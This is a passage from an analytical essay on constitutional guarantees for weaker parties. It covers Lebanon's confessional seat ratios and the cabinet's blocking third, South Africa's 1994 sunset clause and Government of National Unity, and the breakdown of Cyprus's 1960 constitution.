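Christians were strong in 1943 but had reason to expect a decline, since they emigrated more and tended to have smaller families. They therefore fit the description of a weaker party. But the pact gave them six of every eleven seats, a 54.5 percent majority, which is far more than a veto requires. In the five-round example, a bigger guarantee gave the stronger party more to gain from an override. In Lebanon, that gain also grew as the population changed.

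No Lebanese government has held a national census since 1932. If a new count had put Muslims at, for illustration, 60 percent of the population and parliament had redistributed its 99 seats to match, Christians would have dropped from 54 seats to about 40 and lost their majority. A powerful Maronite presidency would also have been harder to defend. Sunni leaders had something to lose too, because a count might have shown that Shiites outnumbered them, which would have given Shiites a better claim to the premiership. Without a census, the growing communities could say that the ratio was out of date but could not prove by how much.

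The size of the gap is still uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Ta'if Accord* describes the Christian majority behind the old ratio as a "fiction" and puts the later Muslim share of the population at 70 to 75 percent. WBUR (2011) reported that Shiites, Sunnis and Christians each made up about a third of the population.

### How far the ratio caused the war

A short civil conflict in 1958 ended after American marines landed in Beirut. The war that began in 1975 lasted 15 years. Arab News' *Taif's peace pact for Lebanon* attributes it partly to the failure to reallocate seats as the Muslim population grew.

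Historians disagree about how much the fixed shares of power contributed to the civil war. Michael Hudson's *The Precarious Republic* (1968) warned before the war that the political system was too rigid to absorb rapid social change. Fawwaz Traboulsi gives more weight to inequality, especially between Beirut and the poor, largely Shiite regions outside it. Farid el-Khazen, in *The Breakdown of the State in Lebanon* (2000), mainly blames the armed Palestinian organisations that operated from Lebanon after 1967 and the regional conflict they brought with them. In his view, the Lebanese could probably have managed their own disagreements.

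The timing supports el-Khazen, because the ratio had been out of date for years before 1975, while the Palestinian fighters Jordan expelled in 1970 and 1971 had only recently arrived. An episode early in the war also supports him. In February 1976 President Suleiman Frangieh announced a Syrian-backed plan for equal numbers of Christian and Muslim deputies, but the fighting went on for another 14 years. Kamal Jumblatt, who led the opposing alliance of left-wing and Muslim parties, wanted to abolish religious quotas altogether.

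The ratio may still have mattered. By 1976 the militias had dead to avenge and territory to hold, and the same offer might have achieved more in 1970. The ratio also weakened the state's response. Many Muslims saw the army as an instrument of a Maronite president, so politicians hesitated to use it against the militias for fear that it would split, as it did in 1976.

### What Taif changed

In October 1989, 62 of the surviving deputies from the 1972 parliament met in the Saudi resort of Taif. Arab News counts 32 Christians and 30 Muslims among them. After 23 days they agreed on a settlement, which parliament wrote into the constitution in 1990.

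| | Under the National Pact | After Taif |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and Muslim deputies | 54 and 45 | 54 and 54, later 64 and 64 |
| President | A Maronite who led the executive | A Maronite with much weaker powers |
| Prime minister | A Sunni who answered to the president | A Sunni who answers to parliament |
| Executive power | Mainly with the president | With the cabinet, half Christian and half Muslim |

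The settlement raised the number of parliamentary seats from 99 to 108, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*. All nine new seats went to Muslims, so Christians lost their majority without losing any seats. That probably made the change easier for the Christian deputies who had to approve it. Christians lost more power through the changes to the presidency. The president had previously appointed the prime minister, who answered to him, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Taif Agreement*.

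The accord replaced one fixed ratio with another. If Christians make up a third of the population, their proportional share of today's 128 seats would be about 43, but they hold 64. Each Christian seat then represents half as many people as each Muslim seat. Muslim leaders had reason to accept the new ratio because it was better for them than six to five and the text presented it as temporary.

The accord made the abolition of political sectarianism a "fundamental national objective" and required parliament to pursue it through a phased plan (Peace Accords Matrix's *Education Reform*). Once voters had elected a chamber without religious quotas, a new senate would represent the religious communities and have power only over "crucial issues" (Peace Accords Matrix's *Legislative Branch Reform*). This was a sensible exchange, in which a shrinking community would have given up its extra seats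 in the main chamber for guaranteed representation in a senate with limited powers.

But the plan had no deadline, unlike South Africa's transitional guarantees, and parliament has never carried it out. Christian deputies would immediately give up seats in exchange for a senate whose powers nobody had defined. Many Muslim politicians also owe their posts to the quotas, so they had less reason to press for the change than one would expect from the size of their communities.

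### Eleven ministers out of thirty

Under the Taif accord, ministers must seek consensus and vote if they cannot reach it. A majority is enough on most subjects, but fourteen basic ones, including war and peace, treaties, the budget, the election law and senior appointments, need two thirds of the whole cabinet. The cabinet cannot meet unless two thirds of its members attend, and it counts as resigned if it "loses more than 1/3 of its members", according to the accord's text in the legal database CYRILLA.

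These rules let just over a third of the ministers, which the Lebanese call the blocking third, obstruct the rest in three ways. In a cabinet of 30, a listed decision needs 20 votes, so if 11 ministers vote against it, only 19 remain. If the 11 stay away, the cabinet has no quorum, and if they resign, it falls. In a cabinet of 24 the number is nine, because eight resignations would be exactly a third and the rule requires more.

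The veto is not assigned to any particular community. A 30-member cabinet usually has 15 Christians, six Sunnis, six Shiites and three Druze, and 11 ministers are needed to block a listed decision. The Christians could do so if they agreed, but their main parties have belonged to rival alliances since 2005. The Shiites cannot reach 11 without partners. The veto has therefore mostly served coalitions that cross religious lines, although it came from a settlement between religious communities.

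### From the walkout of 2006 to Doha

The rival alliances formed after a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in February 2005 and Syria withdrew its troops. March 14, led by Hariri's mainly Sunni Future Movement, had Western and Saudi support. March 8 included the two main Shiite parties, Amal and Hezbollah. Hezbollah had its own army and Iranian backing. The Free Patriotic Movement of the Maronite general Michel Aoun later joined March 8.

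In November 2006 the March 14 majority was about to approve a UN-backed tribunal for Hariri's killers. Hezbollah and Amal had received the draft less than two days before the vote, according to MERIP's *Lebanon Against Itself Again* (2011). The five Shiite ministers and a Christian ally resigned from the 24-member cabinet. They were three ministers short of a blocking third, so they argued that a cabinet without Shiites violated the constitution's requirement to represent all the major communities. Prime Minister Fouad Siniora rejected their resignations and continued to govern.

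The speaker of parliament, Amal's leader Nabih Berri, then refused to convene the chamber to ratify the tribunal. But the opposition could obstruct only Lebanese institutions, and in May 2007 the UN Security Council created the tribunal by resolution.

An 18-month sit-in in central Beirut put pressure on Siniora but did not remove him. In May 2008 his government ordered the dismantling of Hezbollah's private telephone network and dismissed the head of airport security, whom many considered a Hezbollah ally. Hezbollah and its allies sent gunmen into areas of Beirut that March 14 controlled. WBUR reports that 81 people were killed in that year's clashes, while MERIP mentions claims of close to 200. The government withdrew both decisions within days.

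The two camps then met in Doha, Qatar. They agreed on a new president, the army commander Michel Suleiman, and on a 30-member cabinet with 16 ministers from March 14, 11 from the opposition and three chosen by Suleiman. The opposition now had its blocking third, but it still could not take decisions "at will", as The Washington Institute observed, because it had no majority.

March 14 also promised not to govern unilaterally, and the opposition promised not to bring down the government, so each side limited its own main power. No outsider agreed to enforce either promise, and if one side broke its promise, the other could treat that as permission to break its own.

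### The fall of the government in January 2011

After the 2009 election, Saad Hariri, Rafik's son, formed a cabinet with 15 ministers from March 14, ten from the opposition and five chosen by Suleiman. On paper, the opposition was one seat short of the blocking third it had held before.

On 12 January 2011 the ten resigned because Hariri would not disown the tribunal, which they expected to accuse members of Hezbollah. An eleventh minister, close to Suleiman, resigned with them and supplied "the minimum number of resignations required", according to Mail & Guardian's *Lebanon president asks ex-govt to act as caretakers* (2011). Suleiman cited the constitution's one-third rule and asked the cabinet to stay on as caretakers. Keeping a bloc one seat below the threshold protects a government only if no supposedly neutral minister sides with that bloc.

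Hariri's supporters called the resignations a coup. MERIP, whose account is more critical of the tribunal than of Hezbollah, argued that the opposition had followed the constitution and had broken only the promise it made at Doha. It added that March 14 had already broken its own promise by continuing to support the tribunal.

The blocking third could remove Hariri, but choosing his successor took a majority in parliament. The opposition gained one when the Druze leader Walid Jumblatt and some independent deputies changed sides and backed Najib Mikati, a Sunni businessman. The tribunal went ahead, and its prosecutor submitted his first indictment for a judge's approval within days of the cabinet's fall.

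### Leaving the presidency empty

Parliament elects the president, who needs the votes of two thirds of the deputies in the first round and an absolute majority in any later one. The constitution is unclear about how many deputies must attend, according to *Lebanon Constitutional Law*. In practice, speakers of parliament have required two thirds, or 86 of the 128, in every round.

A candidate can therefore win with 65 votes, but 43 deputies can prevent the vote by staying away. The practice resembles the quorum rule in Bosnia's House of Peoples, except that the Lebanese boycotters can come from any community. It has contributed to three long vacancies:

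| Vacancy | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to May 2008 | 6 months | Suleiman's election after Doha |
| May 2014 to October 2016 | 29 months | Election of Michel Aoun, whose bloc had boycotted with Hezbollah |
| October 2022 to January 2025 | 26 months | Election of the army commander Joseph Aoun (no relation) |

Deputies openly used the quorum rule to block a vote in June 2023. Jihad Azour, the candidate of Hezbollah's opponents, led the first round by 59 votes to 51, and deputies from Hezbollah's camp then left before a second round could begin. Azour was still six votes short of a majority and might not have won the second round, but the walkout removed the risk that he would.

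Supporters of the high quorum say that a president who represents the whole country should not take office against the will of a third of its deputies. But a vacancy hurts some parties much more than others. The cabinet takes over the president's powers, so the Maronites lose the use of the one office that both the National Pact and Taif reserved for them. During the last vacancy they could not expect a new government either, because the president must sign the decree appointing one. Lebanon had only caretaker ministers for more than two years, according to L'Orient Today's *After two years of caretaker governance and three weeks of negotiations* (2025).

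### Hezbollah's vetoes and Hezbollah's arms

Other militias gave up their heavy weapons after the civil war, but Hezbollah kept its arsenal, with Syrian support, as a "resistance" to the Israeli occupation of southern Lebanon. The next table compares the cabinet seats that the party and its allies held with the number they needed to block decisions.

| Cabinet | Needed to block | Seats held |
|---|---|---|
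| Siniora, 2006 (24 members) | 9 | 6 |
| After Doha, 2008 (30 members) | 11 | 11 |
| Saad Hariri, 2009 to 2011 (30 members) | 11 | 10 |
| Nawaf Salam, from 2025 (24 members) | 9 | 4 or 5 |

Hezbollah's veto came partly from its weapons. By using them for a week in May 2008, it won concessions that a walkout and 18 months of protest had not, including the blocking third agreed at Doha.

The later episodes are harder to explain by arms alone. The 11 ministers who resigned in January 2011 did so lawfully, and only two of them belonged to Hezbollah, while four came from Michel Aoun's party. Hezbollah has also had only about a third of the 43 deputies needed to block a presidential election, so it depended on allies there too. Fear may have helped to win some of them. Jumblatt's followers had fought Hezbollah in 2008, and he had good reason to avoid another fight, although he said he changed sides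 because of the tribunal's conduct.

Hezbollah's weapons seem to have mattered most when a government threatened them, while seats and quorums determined who became president or prime minister and when. If that is right, reforming the voting rules would have made Lebanon easier to govern but would have done little to disarm Hezbollah.

### A cabinet without a blocking third

Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the war that ended with a ceasefire in November 2024. On 9 January 2025 parliament elected Joseph Aoun president, ending a vacancy of more than two years (Amnesty International 2025). He won 71 votes in the first round, short of the 86 he needed, and 99 in the second, after talks with Hezbollah and Amal. Even weakened, the two parties could still delay the choice, though this time for only a few hours.

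Aoun named Nawaf Salam, a former president of the International Court of Justice, to form a government. Hezbollah and Amal demanded the right to name all the Shiite ministers and insisted on a Shiite finance minister, whose signature is needed on most spending decrees. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged Aoun and Salam above all to refuse the two parties a blocking third.

The resulting compromise let Amal choose four ministers, including the finance minister, and approve a fifth, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Free Patriotic Movement stayed outside the government, so the two Shiite parties had no large Christian partner to help them reach the nine ministers needed for a blocking third. The French institute IRIS called the absence of a blocking third one of the new government's major successes.

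The cabinet decided in August 2025 to disarm Hezbollah gradually, and in September it welcomed the army's plan for doing so. On 2 March 2026, hours after Hezbollah fired rockets and drones at Israel, the cabinet banned its military activities (The Straits Times' *Lebanese state bans Hezbollah military activities*). Five ministers could not have blocked these decisions even if each decision had needed a two-thirds majority, because that required only 16 ministers and there were 19 others.

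Carrying out the decisions has been slower. In October 2026 the authorities stopped a truck carrying half a tonne of Hezbollah's explosives to Beirut. The cabinet considered sending the case to the Judicial Council, a special court for state security, but on 22 October it postponed the referral until investigators had finished. Naharnet's *All you need to know about Thursday's Cabinet session* (2026) cites local media reports that Berri had advised this to avoid a confrontation, and that the Shiite ministers had attended only after receiving guarantees against a surprise vote. Hezbollah had no formal veto over the referral, but the cabinet delayed it for 40 days, compared with the 30 days that Belgium's alarm bell allows.

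On 1 December the cabinet referred the case anyway. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, but Amal's two did not join them (Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026)). That made it harder for Hezbollah to repeat the 2006 argument that the cabinet no longer represented Shiites. Hezbollah's supporters blocked roads around Beirut, and a car hit and killed a soldier during the unrest. Hezbollah accused the government of bringing Lebanon to the "brink of internal explosion" (Khaleej Times' *Lebanon govt hardens stance on Hezbollah; soldier killed in street protests* (2026)).

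Hezbollah argues that disarming would mean giving in to Israel and the United States while Israeli forces still occupy part of the south. It now also resembles Fearon's declining state. If it disarms, it will have to rely on promises from rivals who are growing stronger, under a constitution that reserves half the seats for Christians and lets Shiite ministers block a decision only with allies from other communities.

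## Giving the guarantee an end date: South Africa

South Africa's negotiators set an end date for their guarantee. Lebanon's leaders had agreed in 1989 to phase out their fixed religious shares without setting a date, and the shares remain. The National Party had governed South Africa since 1948 under apartheid, which reserved political power for the white minority. In 1994 it held the first election open to all races, knowing that it would lose. In return, it obtained protections that included a place in government for five years.

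### From a permanent share to a temporary one

Sisk, in *Power Sharing and International Mediation in Ethnic Conflicts*, counts white South Africans among the permanent minorities that fear elections. Nathan, who negotiated with the army in 1993 on behalf of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, describes both sides' fears in *The Ties That Bind* (2019). The National Party expected a black majority government to marginalise whites, seize their property and take revenge for apartheid. The ANC feared a coup, and also that whites would keep control of the security forces and with it a veto in practice over social and economic change.

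President F. W. de Klerk wanted the constitution to entrench power-sharing, while ANC leader Nelson Mandela wanted ordinary majority rule, according to The Independent's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule*. In September 1992 they agreed that an elected body would write the constitution, bound only by principles settled beforehand (the text is in the Peace Agreements Database). They had not agreed whether the majority would have to share power afterwards.

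Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, proposed a sunset clause that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years. He made the proposal in *Negotiations* (1992), an article in African Communist, and suggested three to five years in an interview with Carlin (1992), *ANC radical softens his line*. He pointed out that even if the ANC won 70 percent of the vote, the civil service, courts, army and police would be the same the day after the election as the day before. He wanted to offer officials jobs, pensions and, where necessary, amnesty, so that they had less reason to sabotage the new government, and he called his motivation "purely selfish." We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* notes that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

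Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, replied that by keeping the old officials and officers the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". Slovo answered that the minority parties would not be able to paralyse the cabinet, and that he rejected permanent power-sharing outright. He also thought it risky to hold out for a complete surrender, because the economy was getting worse and the ANC might be in no better position two years later. Dixon (1992) quotes both men in *Winning democracy in South Africa*.

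The committee adopted a policy based on Slovo's paper in November 1992, and by early 1993 the two sides had settled on five years of power-sharing. TIME wrote that the National Party had "abandoned its dream" of making power-sharing permanent. Colin Eglin of the liberal Democratic Party told The Independent that de Klerk could not have hoped for a better deal.

### Why accept protection that expires?

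In the five-round example, a guarantee of 25 in each of the last four rounds made peace as good as war for the weaker party. A guarantee of 50 in rounds two and three, and nothing afterwards, would have the same effect.

Now suppose that the weaker party's supporters still run much of the army and civil service in round two, so an override would subtract 110 from the stronger party's payoff. As the stronger party replaces them, the deduction falls to 60 in round three and 10 in later rounds.

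| Override at the start of | Cost | Gain if the guarantee is 25 in every round | Gain if it is 50 in rounds two and three only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round two | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Round three | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Round four | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Round five | 10 | 25 | 0 |

The stronger party does best under the longer guarantee by waiting until round four to break it, when it gains 50 and loses 10. This leaves the weaker party with 150 in total. The stronger party never gains from breaking the shorter guarantee, so the weaker party gets 200. A shorter guarantee can therefore be worth more to the weaker party if that party cannot enforce the later years of a longer one.

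This works in the example because the weaker party can keep the money. Five years of cabinet seats are worth much less unless the party uses them to get something that lasts.

### Five years in government

The parties wrote their bargain into the South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993* (1993), usually called the interim constitution. It took effect on 27 April 1994 and created a Government of National Unity. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly (5 percent) could claim a share of the cabinet, and a party with at least 80 seats could name a deputy president.

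| Party | Seats in 1994 | Cabinet posts under the formula | Deputy president |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 252 | 18 | Yes |
| National Party | 82 | 6 | Yes |
| Inkatha Freedom Party | 43 | 3 | No |
| Four smaller parties | 23 | 0 | No |

The formula divides the total seats of the participating parties (377) by the number of ministerial posts plus one (28). A party was therefore entitled to one post for every 13.46 seats it held, which gave the National Party, with 82 seats, six posts.

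The National Party cleared the 80-seat threshold for naming a deputy president by only two seats, but it would have got the post anyway, because the second-largest party could also name one if only one party reached the threshold.

None of these posts carried a veto, and the National Party had no equivalent of Lebanon's blocking third. Under the interim constitution, decisions that the president took "in consultation with" others needed their agreement, while decisions taken "after consultation" only required the president to consider their views seriously. The president allocated ministries after consultation, and the president's decision prevailed if the parties disagreed. Each party's leader could choose which of its members filled its posts. The deputy presidents took turns to chair the cabinet, but the president had to ratify any decision made while they chaired it. The cabinet was supposed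 to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit" while also considering "the need for effective government".

Officials received firmer promises. They kept their jobs, subject to later laws, and the government could not reduce their pensionable salaries. The old government could not use these rules to hand out favours before it left office, because a commission under a judge could reverse improper contracts and promotions made between April 1993 and September 1994.

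The closing passage of the constitution required amnesty for politically motivated acts committed before a cut-off date and left Parliament to design the process. Parliament later set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, whose amnesty committee required applicants to disclose fully what they had done. An amnesty does not need to be renewed after an election, as a cabinet seat does.

### The principles that outlasted the five years

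The interim constitution also set out 34 Constitutional Principles that the next constitution had to follow. They required, among other things, enforceable rights, independent courts, an independent central bank, protection for languages and cultures, and, in general, proportional representation. None required a minority veto or mentioned property by name.

The National Assembly and the Senate sat together as the Constitutional Assembly to write the new text, which needed a two-thirds majority. According to South African History Online, the ANC had 312 of the 490 members and the National Party had 99. Two thirds was 327, so the ANC was 15 votes short. The National Party could not block the text even with Inkatha's 48 members. The ANC could have reached exactly 327 with the Democratic Party's ten members and the Pan Africanist Congress's five.

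Deadlock would also have favoured the ANC. If the text failed to win two thirds and a panel of experts could not find a solution, a simple majority could send it to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent. The ANC had won almost 63 percent of the vote in 1994. If the referendum failed, voters would elect a new Assembly, which could pass a constitution with 60 percent of its members.

The Constitutional Court was therefore a more important safeguard than the voting threshold. No text could take effect, even after a referendum, until the court had certified that it complied with all the principles. A fifth of the Constitutional Assembly, or 98 members, could ask the court for an opinion on a draft, and the National Party had just enough members to do this alone. Parliament could not amend the principles, the certification requirement or the clause that protected them, however large its majority.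 Mandela, de Klerk and Inkatha's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, agreed on 19 April 1994 to add protection for the Zulu monarchy to the principles. They specified that this had to happen before 27 April, when the ban on amendments would take effect.

On 6 September 1996 the court refused to certify the text the Assembly had adopted in May. It objected, among other things, that the powers of the provinces were too weak and that the constitution, including its bill of rights, was too easy to amend. The Assembly revised the text, and the court certified it in December. The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (1996) came into force on 4 February 1997.

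Most amendments now need a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly. A change to the bill of rights also needs the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber, and a change to the country's founding values needs 75 percent of the Assembly and six provinces. The bill of rights includes the property clause, which prohibits arbitrary seizure and requires "just and equitable" compensation for expropriation. The clause also allows the state to expropriate property for land reform, and the state can pay less than market value.

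### The National Party leaves early

On 9 May 1996, the day after the Constitutional Assembly adopted its text, de Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the government. The principles required the unity government to continue until 30 April 1999, but the new constitution did not require power-sharing after that. De Klerk thought his party would be more effective in opposition, and its ministers left at the end of June.

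A single party can bring down Northern Ireland's Executive by resigning, but South Africa's interim constitution divided cabinet posts only among the parties willing to serve. If every minority party had left, the president could have filled the whole cabinet at will. When the National Party left, it gave up almost three years of guaranteed posts, and both the government and the work on the constitution continued. The court refused to certify the first text of the constitution more than two months after the party's ministers had gone.

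The party soon lost most of its support. It renamed itself the New National Party, won 28 seats in 1999 and seven in 2004, and then merged into the ANC. A veto held by the party would have disappeared with it, but the rights in the constitution belonged to individuals, who could go to court whichever party they supported.

### Why the settlement held

Slovo argued that the old government's supporters still controlled the army and the civil service, which explains much of the ANC's caution before 1994. Wantchekon emphasises the steps that made the army a joint force, including the removal of 23 senior officers, supervision by a multiparty transitional council, and the integration of the ANC's fighters. The interim constitution also barred fighters from joining the new army if their organisation boycotted the first election. But the old government's supporters lost leverage as the new government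 appointed its own generals and officials, so this leverage cannot easily explain why the main guarantees survived after 1999.

The courts and the amendment thresholds restrained the majority. The Assembly accepted the court's ruling in 1996 and revised its draft constitution. But complying was easy for the ANC because it kept most of what it wanted. A better test began in 2004, when the ANC won 279 of the 400 seats and control of all nine provinces. For the next five years it had enough votes to change the property clause without help from any other party, but it did not.

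White South Africans also kept most of the country's capital and many of its professional skills, and they could take both abroad. This leverage did not expire in 1999, so it better explains the years after 2004. In 1992, Slovo told an interviewer that the old elite would still hold most of the economic power after an ANC victory (Dixon).

The ANC's restraint would have looked much the same if it had come from conviction. Many of the principles, such as universal suffrage, equality and a ban on racial discrimination, were its own long-standing demands, so it had less to gain by overriding them. The survival of the property clause does not show whether the ANC feared losing investment or preferred a mixed economy. Both probably mattered, and over time they probably mattered more than the remnants of the old army did.

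### Did the bargain protect white wealth?

Critics on the left objected to the negotiations from the start. A Trotskyist polemic in the Marxists' Internet Archive's *Leninist-Trotskyist Tendency Index* predicted that every compromise would strengthen the existing ruling class. In *Sell-Out, or the Culminating Moment?*, Cronin (1994) quotes a student who complained that the talks were pushing ordinary people aside, and an old man who said that "none of us understands the debates".

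Slovo replied that political office would put the ANC in a better position to change the economy, although this would take time. The design of the settlement partly supports him. The cabinet posts expired, and the property clause permits land reform. Officials' pensions cost the new government money, but a civil service that refused to work might have cost it more.

The critics have a stronger case about the protections that did not expire. The constitution's property clause protects property that whites acquired under laws that kept most land out of black ownership, and changing the clause requires a two-thirds vote in the Assembly. In December 2021 an amendment to allow expropriation of land without compensation won 204 votes, 63 short of the 267 it needed. But the threshold does not fully explain the slow pace of redistribution. Some of the votes against came from the Economic Freedom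 Fighters, a radical left-wing party that wanted the amendment to go further. The ANC also had enough votes to amend the clause from 2004 to 2009, and successive governments could have spent more on buying land without changing it.

### When an end date helps

A sunset clause suits a party that is most at risk during the transition, for example from a purge of officials or a wave of prosecutions. While in office, the party can obtain protections that do not depend on staying there, such as an amnesty or an independent court. Because the majority only has to wait for the clause to expire, Slovo could defend power-sharing to ANC members who would have rejected a permanent veto.

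It also helps if the weaker party has some prospect of power after the date. The ANC's 2024 coalition was also called the Government of National Unity, but no guarantee required it. The ANC had won only 159 of the 400 seats and needed partners, including the Democratic Alliance, which draws much of its support from white voters. These partners had leverage that the National Party lacked in 1994, when the ANC had 252 seats and could govern alone. The lasting rule of proportional representation mattered because the ANC, with 40 percent of the vote and divided opponents, might well have kept its majority under first past the post.

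If the danger will be just as great when the protection expires, an end date only postpones the fear. A group that always votes together and is always outnumbered will be no safer in year six than in year one, and by then it may have lost its influence over the army and the civil service. Unlike Intelsat's European members, such a group cannot expect to grow stronger. If nothing else will protect it once the clause expires, it has the same reason to fight early as Fearon's declining state.

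## Making the stronger party comply: Cyprus

South Africa's negotiators let part of their guarantee expire, whereas Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave the Turkish Cypriot minority vetoes that nobody could lawfully repeal. Three states promised to enforce them. Within four years the Turkish Cypriots could no longer use these vetoes, although the constitution is still formally in force.

### Entrenching a rule and getting round it

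Drafters can entrench a guarantee in three main ways. They can set a high threshold for amending it, such as two thirds of the members from each group. They can give the amendment rule itself the same protection. Or they can forbid amendment altogether, as South Africa did with its 34 principles until the new constitution was ready.

All three stop a majority from changing the text. They are much less use against a majority that leaves the text alone and gets round it in another way:

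- Non-implementation: many guarantees need a law, a budget or appointments before they have any effect, and the majority does not provide them.
- Emergency doctrine: the government argues that a crisis makes it impossible to follow the constitution, and judges accept this.
- Replacing the court: the majority merges, packs or ignores the court that would rule against it.
- A new constitution: the majority adopts a new text in the name of the people and claims that the old amendment rule does not apply.
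- Force: one side seizes offices or territory, and the constitution no longer matters there.

Cyprus went through all of these except a new constitution.

### What the Turkish Cypriots obtained

Britain ruled Cyprus as a colony until August 1960. In that year's census, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*, Greek Cypriots were 77 percent of the population and Turkish Cypriots 18.3 percent. Many Greek Cypriots wanted enosis, or union with Greece, while some Turkish Cypriots wanted to partition the island between Greece and Turkey. Under British rule neither community could impose its choice, but after independence the Greek Cypriots would have enough votes to do so.

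Greece and Turkey agreed on the main terms in Zurich in February 1959. Eight days later Britain and the leaders of the two communities, Archbishop Makarios and Fazıl Küçük, accepted them in London. The settlement ruled out both union and partition. Its 27 points, which appear in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Basic Structure of the Republic of Cyprus*, included these guarantees:

| Subject | Guarantee for Turkish Cypriots |
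|---|---|
| Cabinet | The vice-president and three of ten ministers |
| Civil service | 30 percent of posts, as far as practicable |
| Army of 2,000 | 40 percent of the troops |
| Taxes, municipalities and electoral law | A separate majority among Turkish Cypriot members |
| Foreign affairs, defence and security | A final veto for the vice-president |
| The five largest towns | Separate Turkish municipalities |

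The House of Representatives had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members. Under Article 78 of the *Cyprus Constitution*, a tax law needed a simple majority of the members voting from each community. If all 50 voted, eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a bill that the other 42 members supported. Only members who voted counted, so if just seven Turkish Cypriots voted, four of them could block a bill. A walkout was less useful, because the House needed only 17 members for a quorum and the Greek Cypriots could meet that alone.

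The vice-president's final veto covered only a fixed list of subjects, including treaties, the size and composition of the army, arms imports, martial law and police laws. On other matters he could send a law back once for reconsideration, or ask the Supreme Constitutional Court to annul it as discriminatory. That court had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a president from a neutral country.

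Amending an ordinary article required the votes of two thirds of the members from each community, so six Turkish Cypriot members could block it. Nobody could amend the basic articles taken from the Zurich agreement, of which the Office of the Law Commissioner in Cyprus counts 48. According to a survey on the Turkish Foreign Ministry's website, these include the amendment article itself, so the majority could not repeal it first and then change the others.

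A complete ban on amendment also has a drawback for the weaker party. The Turkish Cypriots could not lawfully trade a veto they rarely needed for a protection they needed more, even if every member of the House agreed. Anyone who wanted to change a basic article had to act outside the constitution.

Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the constitution's basic articles in a separate treaty. If anyone breached the treaty, the three countries were to consult each other. If they could not act together, each could act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created, according to *The Constitution*, a history by the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus (UNFICYP).

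### Promises that needed both sides

Several guarantees could not take effect until the two communities agreed on the details. Papastylianos, in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, counts 31 articles that required the consent or participation of both communities, and notes that the constitution provided no way to resolve a deadlock.

The first serious dispute was over the civil service. The Greek Cypriots said it was not yet practical to fill 30 percent of posts with Turkish Cypriots, but the Turkish Cypriots wanted the quota applied at once. By December 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members were refusing to vote for tax laws in protest. They were trying to enforce the quota with their veto, which was a stronger guarantee than the quota itself. As a result, the state lost its authority to collect some taxes across the whole island.

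But each community also had a Communal Chamber, which ran its schools and religious affairs and could tax its own members. The two communities therefore passed separate tax laws. The veto still cost the government revenue, but the Greek Cypriots could now tax more than three quarters of the population without Turkish Cypriot votes. The Turkish Cypriots, who were generally poorer, had to raise revenue from their own members.

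The army dispute ended in deadlock. Makarios wanted fully mixed units, while Küçük accepted mixed battalions but insisted on separate companies within them. The cabinet voted seven to three for a single integrated army in August 1961, and Küçük vetoed it that October. According to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, this was the only time he used his final veto. Makarios then said the country could not afford an army anyway, and paramilitary forces grew up in both communities. Wantchekon's solution to broken promises was a force that both sides control, but in Cyprus a lawful veto helped prevent one from forming.

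### The municipalities and the court

The constitution required separate municipalities in the five largest towns, but it also required the president and vice-president to reconsider the arrangement within four years. Greek Cypriots feared that dividing the towns would prepare the way for partition. Turkish Cypriot leaders wanted political control over their own community and worried that if one guarantee went unfulfilled, others would too. Neither side could draw a sensible boundary, because Greek and Turkish Cypriots owned property on the same streets.

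The colonial laws that had kept separate municipalities running were due to expire on 31 December 1962. A week earlier, the Turkish Cypriot side accepted a one-year trial of joint councils with generous funding, but Küçük withdrew from the plan at the next meeting. British and American officials believed the new Turkish ambassador had persuaded him. On 31 December, the Greek Cypriot members voted against extending the old laws. Municipal laws needed a separate majority from each community, so they were using the same rule the Turkish Cypriots had used against taxes.

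The Greek Cypriot majority in the cabinet then put the towns under appointed boards, while the Turkish Communal Chamber passed its own law to keep the Turkish municipalities. On 25 April 1963 the Supreme Constitutional Court annulled both measures. It held that separate municipalities were a binding constitutional requirement, but it could not make the House pass the law to create them.

The court's president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, resigned on 21 May. One explanation is that Makarios had said he would not follow the court's rulings. Forsthoff did not mention this in his resignation letter, and complained instead that detectives had been following his assistant. Both may have contributed. His departure left the court without its neutral member, and it stopped functioning that summer.

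### Thirteen points and the end of joint government

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed 13 changes to the constitution. He wanted to abolish the president's and vice-president's vetoes and the separate majorities, unify the municipalities and the courts, and reduce the Turkish Cypriot share of the civil service and the army. In return, the vice-president would stand in when the president was absent. Several of the changes would have altered articles that nobody had the power to amend.

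Turkey rejected the proposals on 16 December. Violence broke out five days later, after police officers killed two Turkish Cypriots. According to Papastylianos, 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots had died by 1 January. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, a quarter of the community, fled into enclaves. In January 1964 Turkish Cypriots left the cabinet, the House and the other state bodies.

### The doctrine of necessity

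The remaining members of the House, all from the Greek Cypriot side, passed a law in July 1964 that merged the two highest courts into a new Supreme Court. The new court soon had to rule on its own legality in *The Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (1964), reported in the Cyprus Law Reports.

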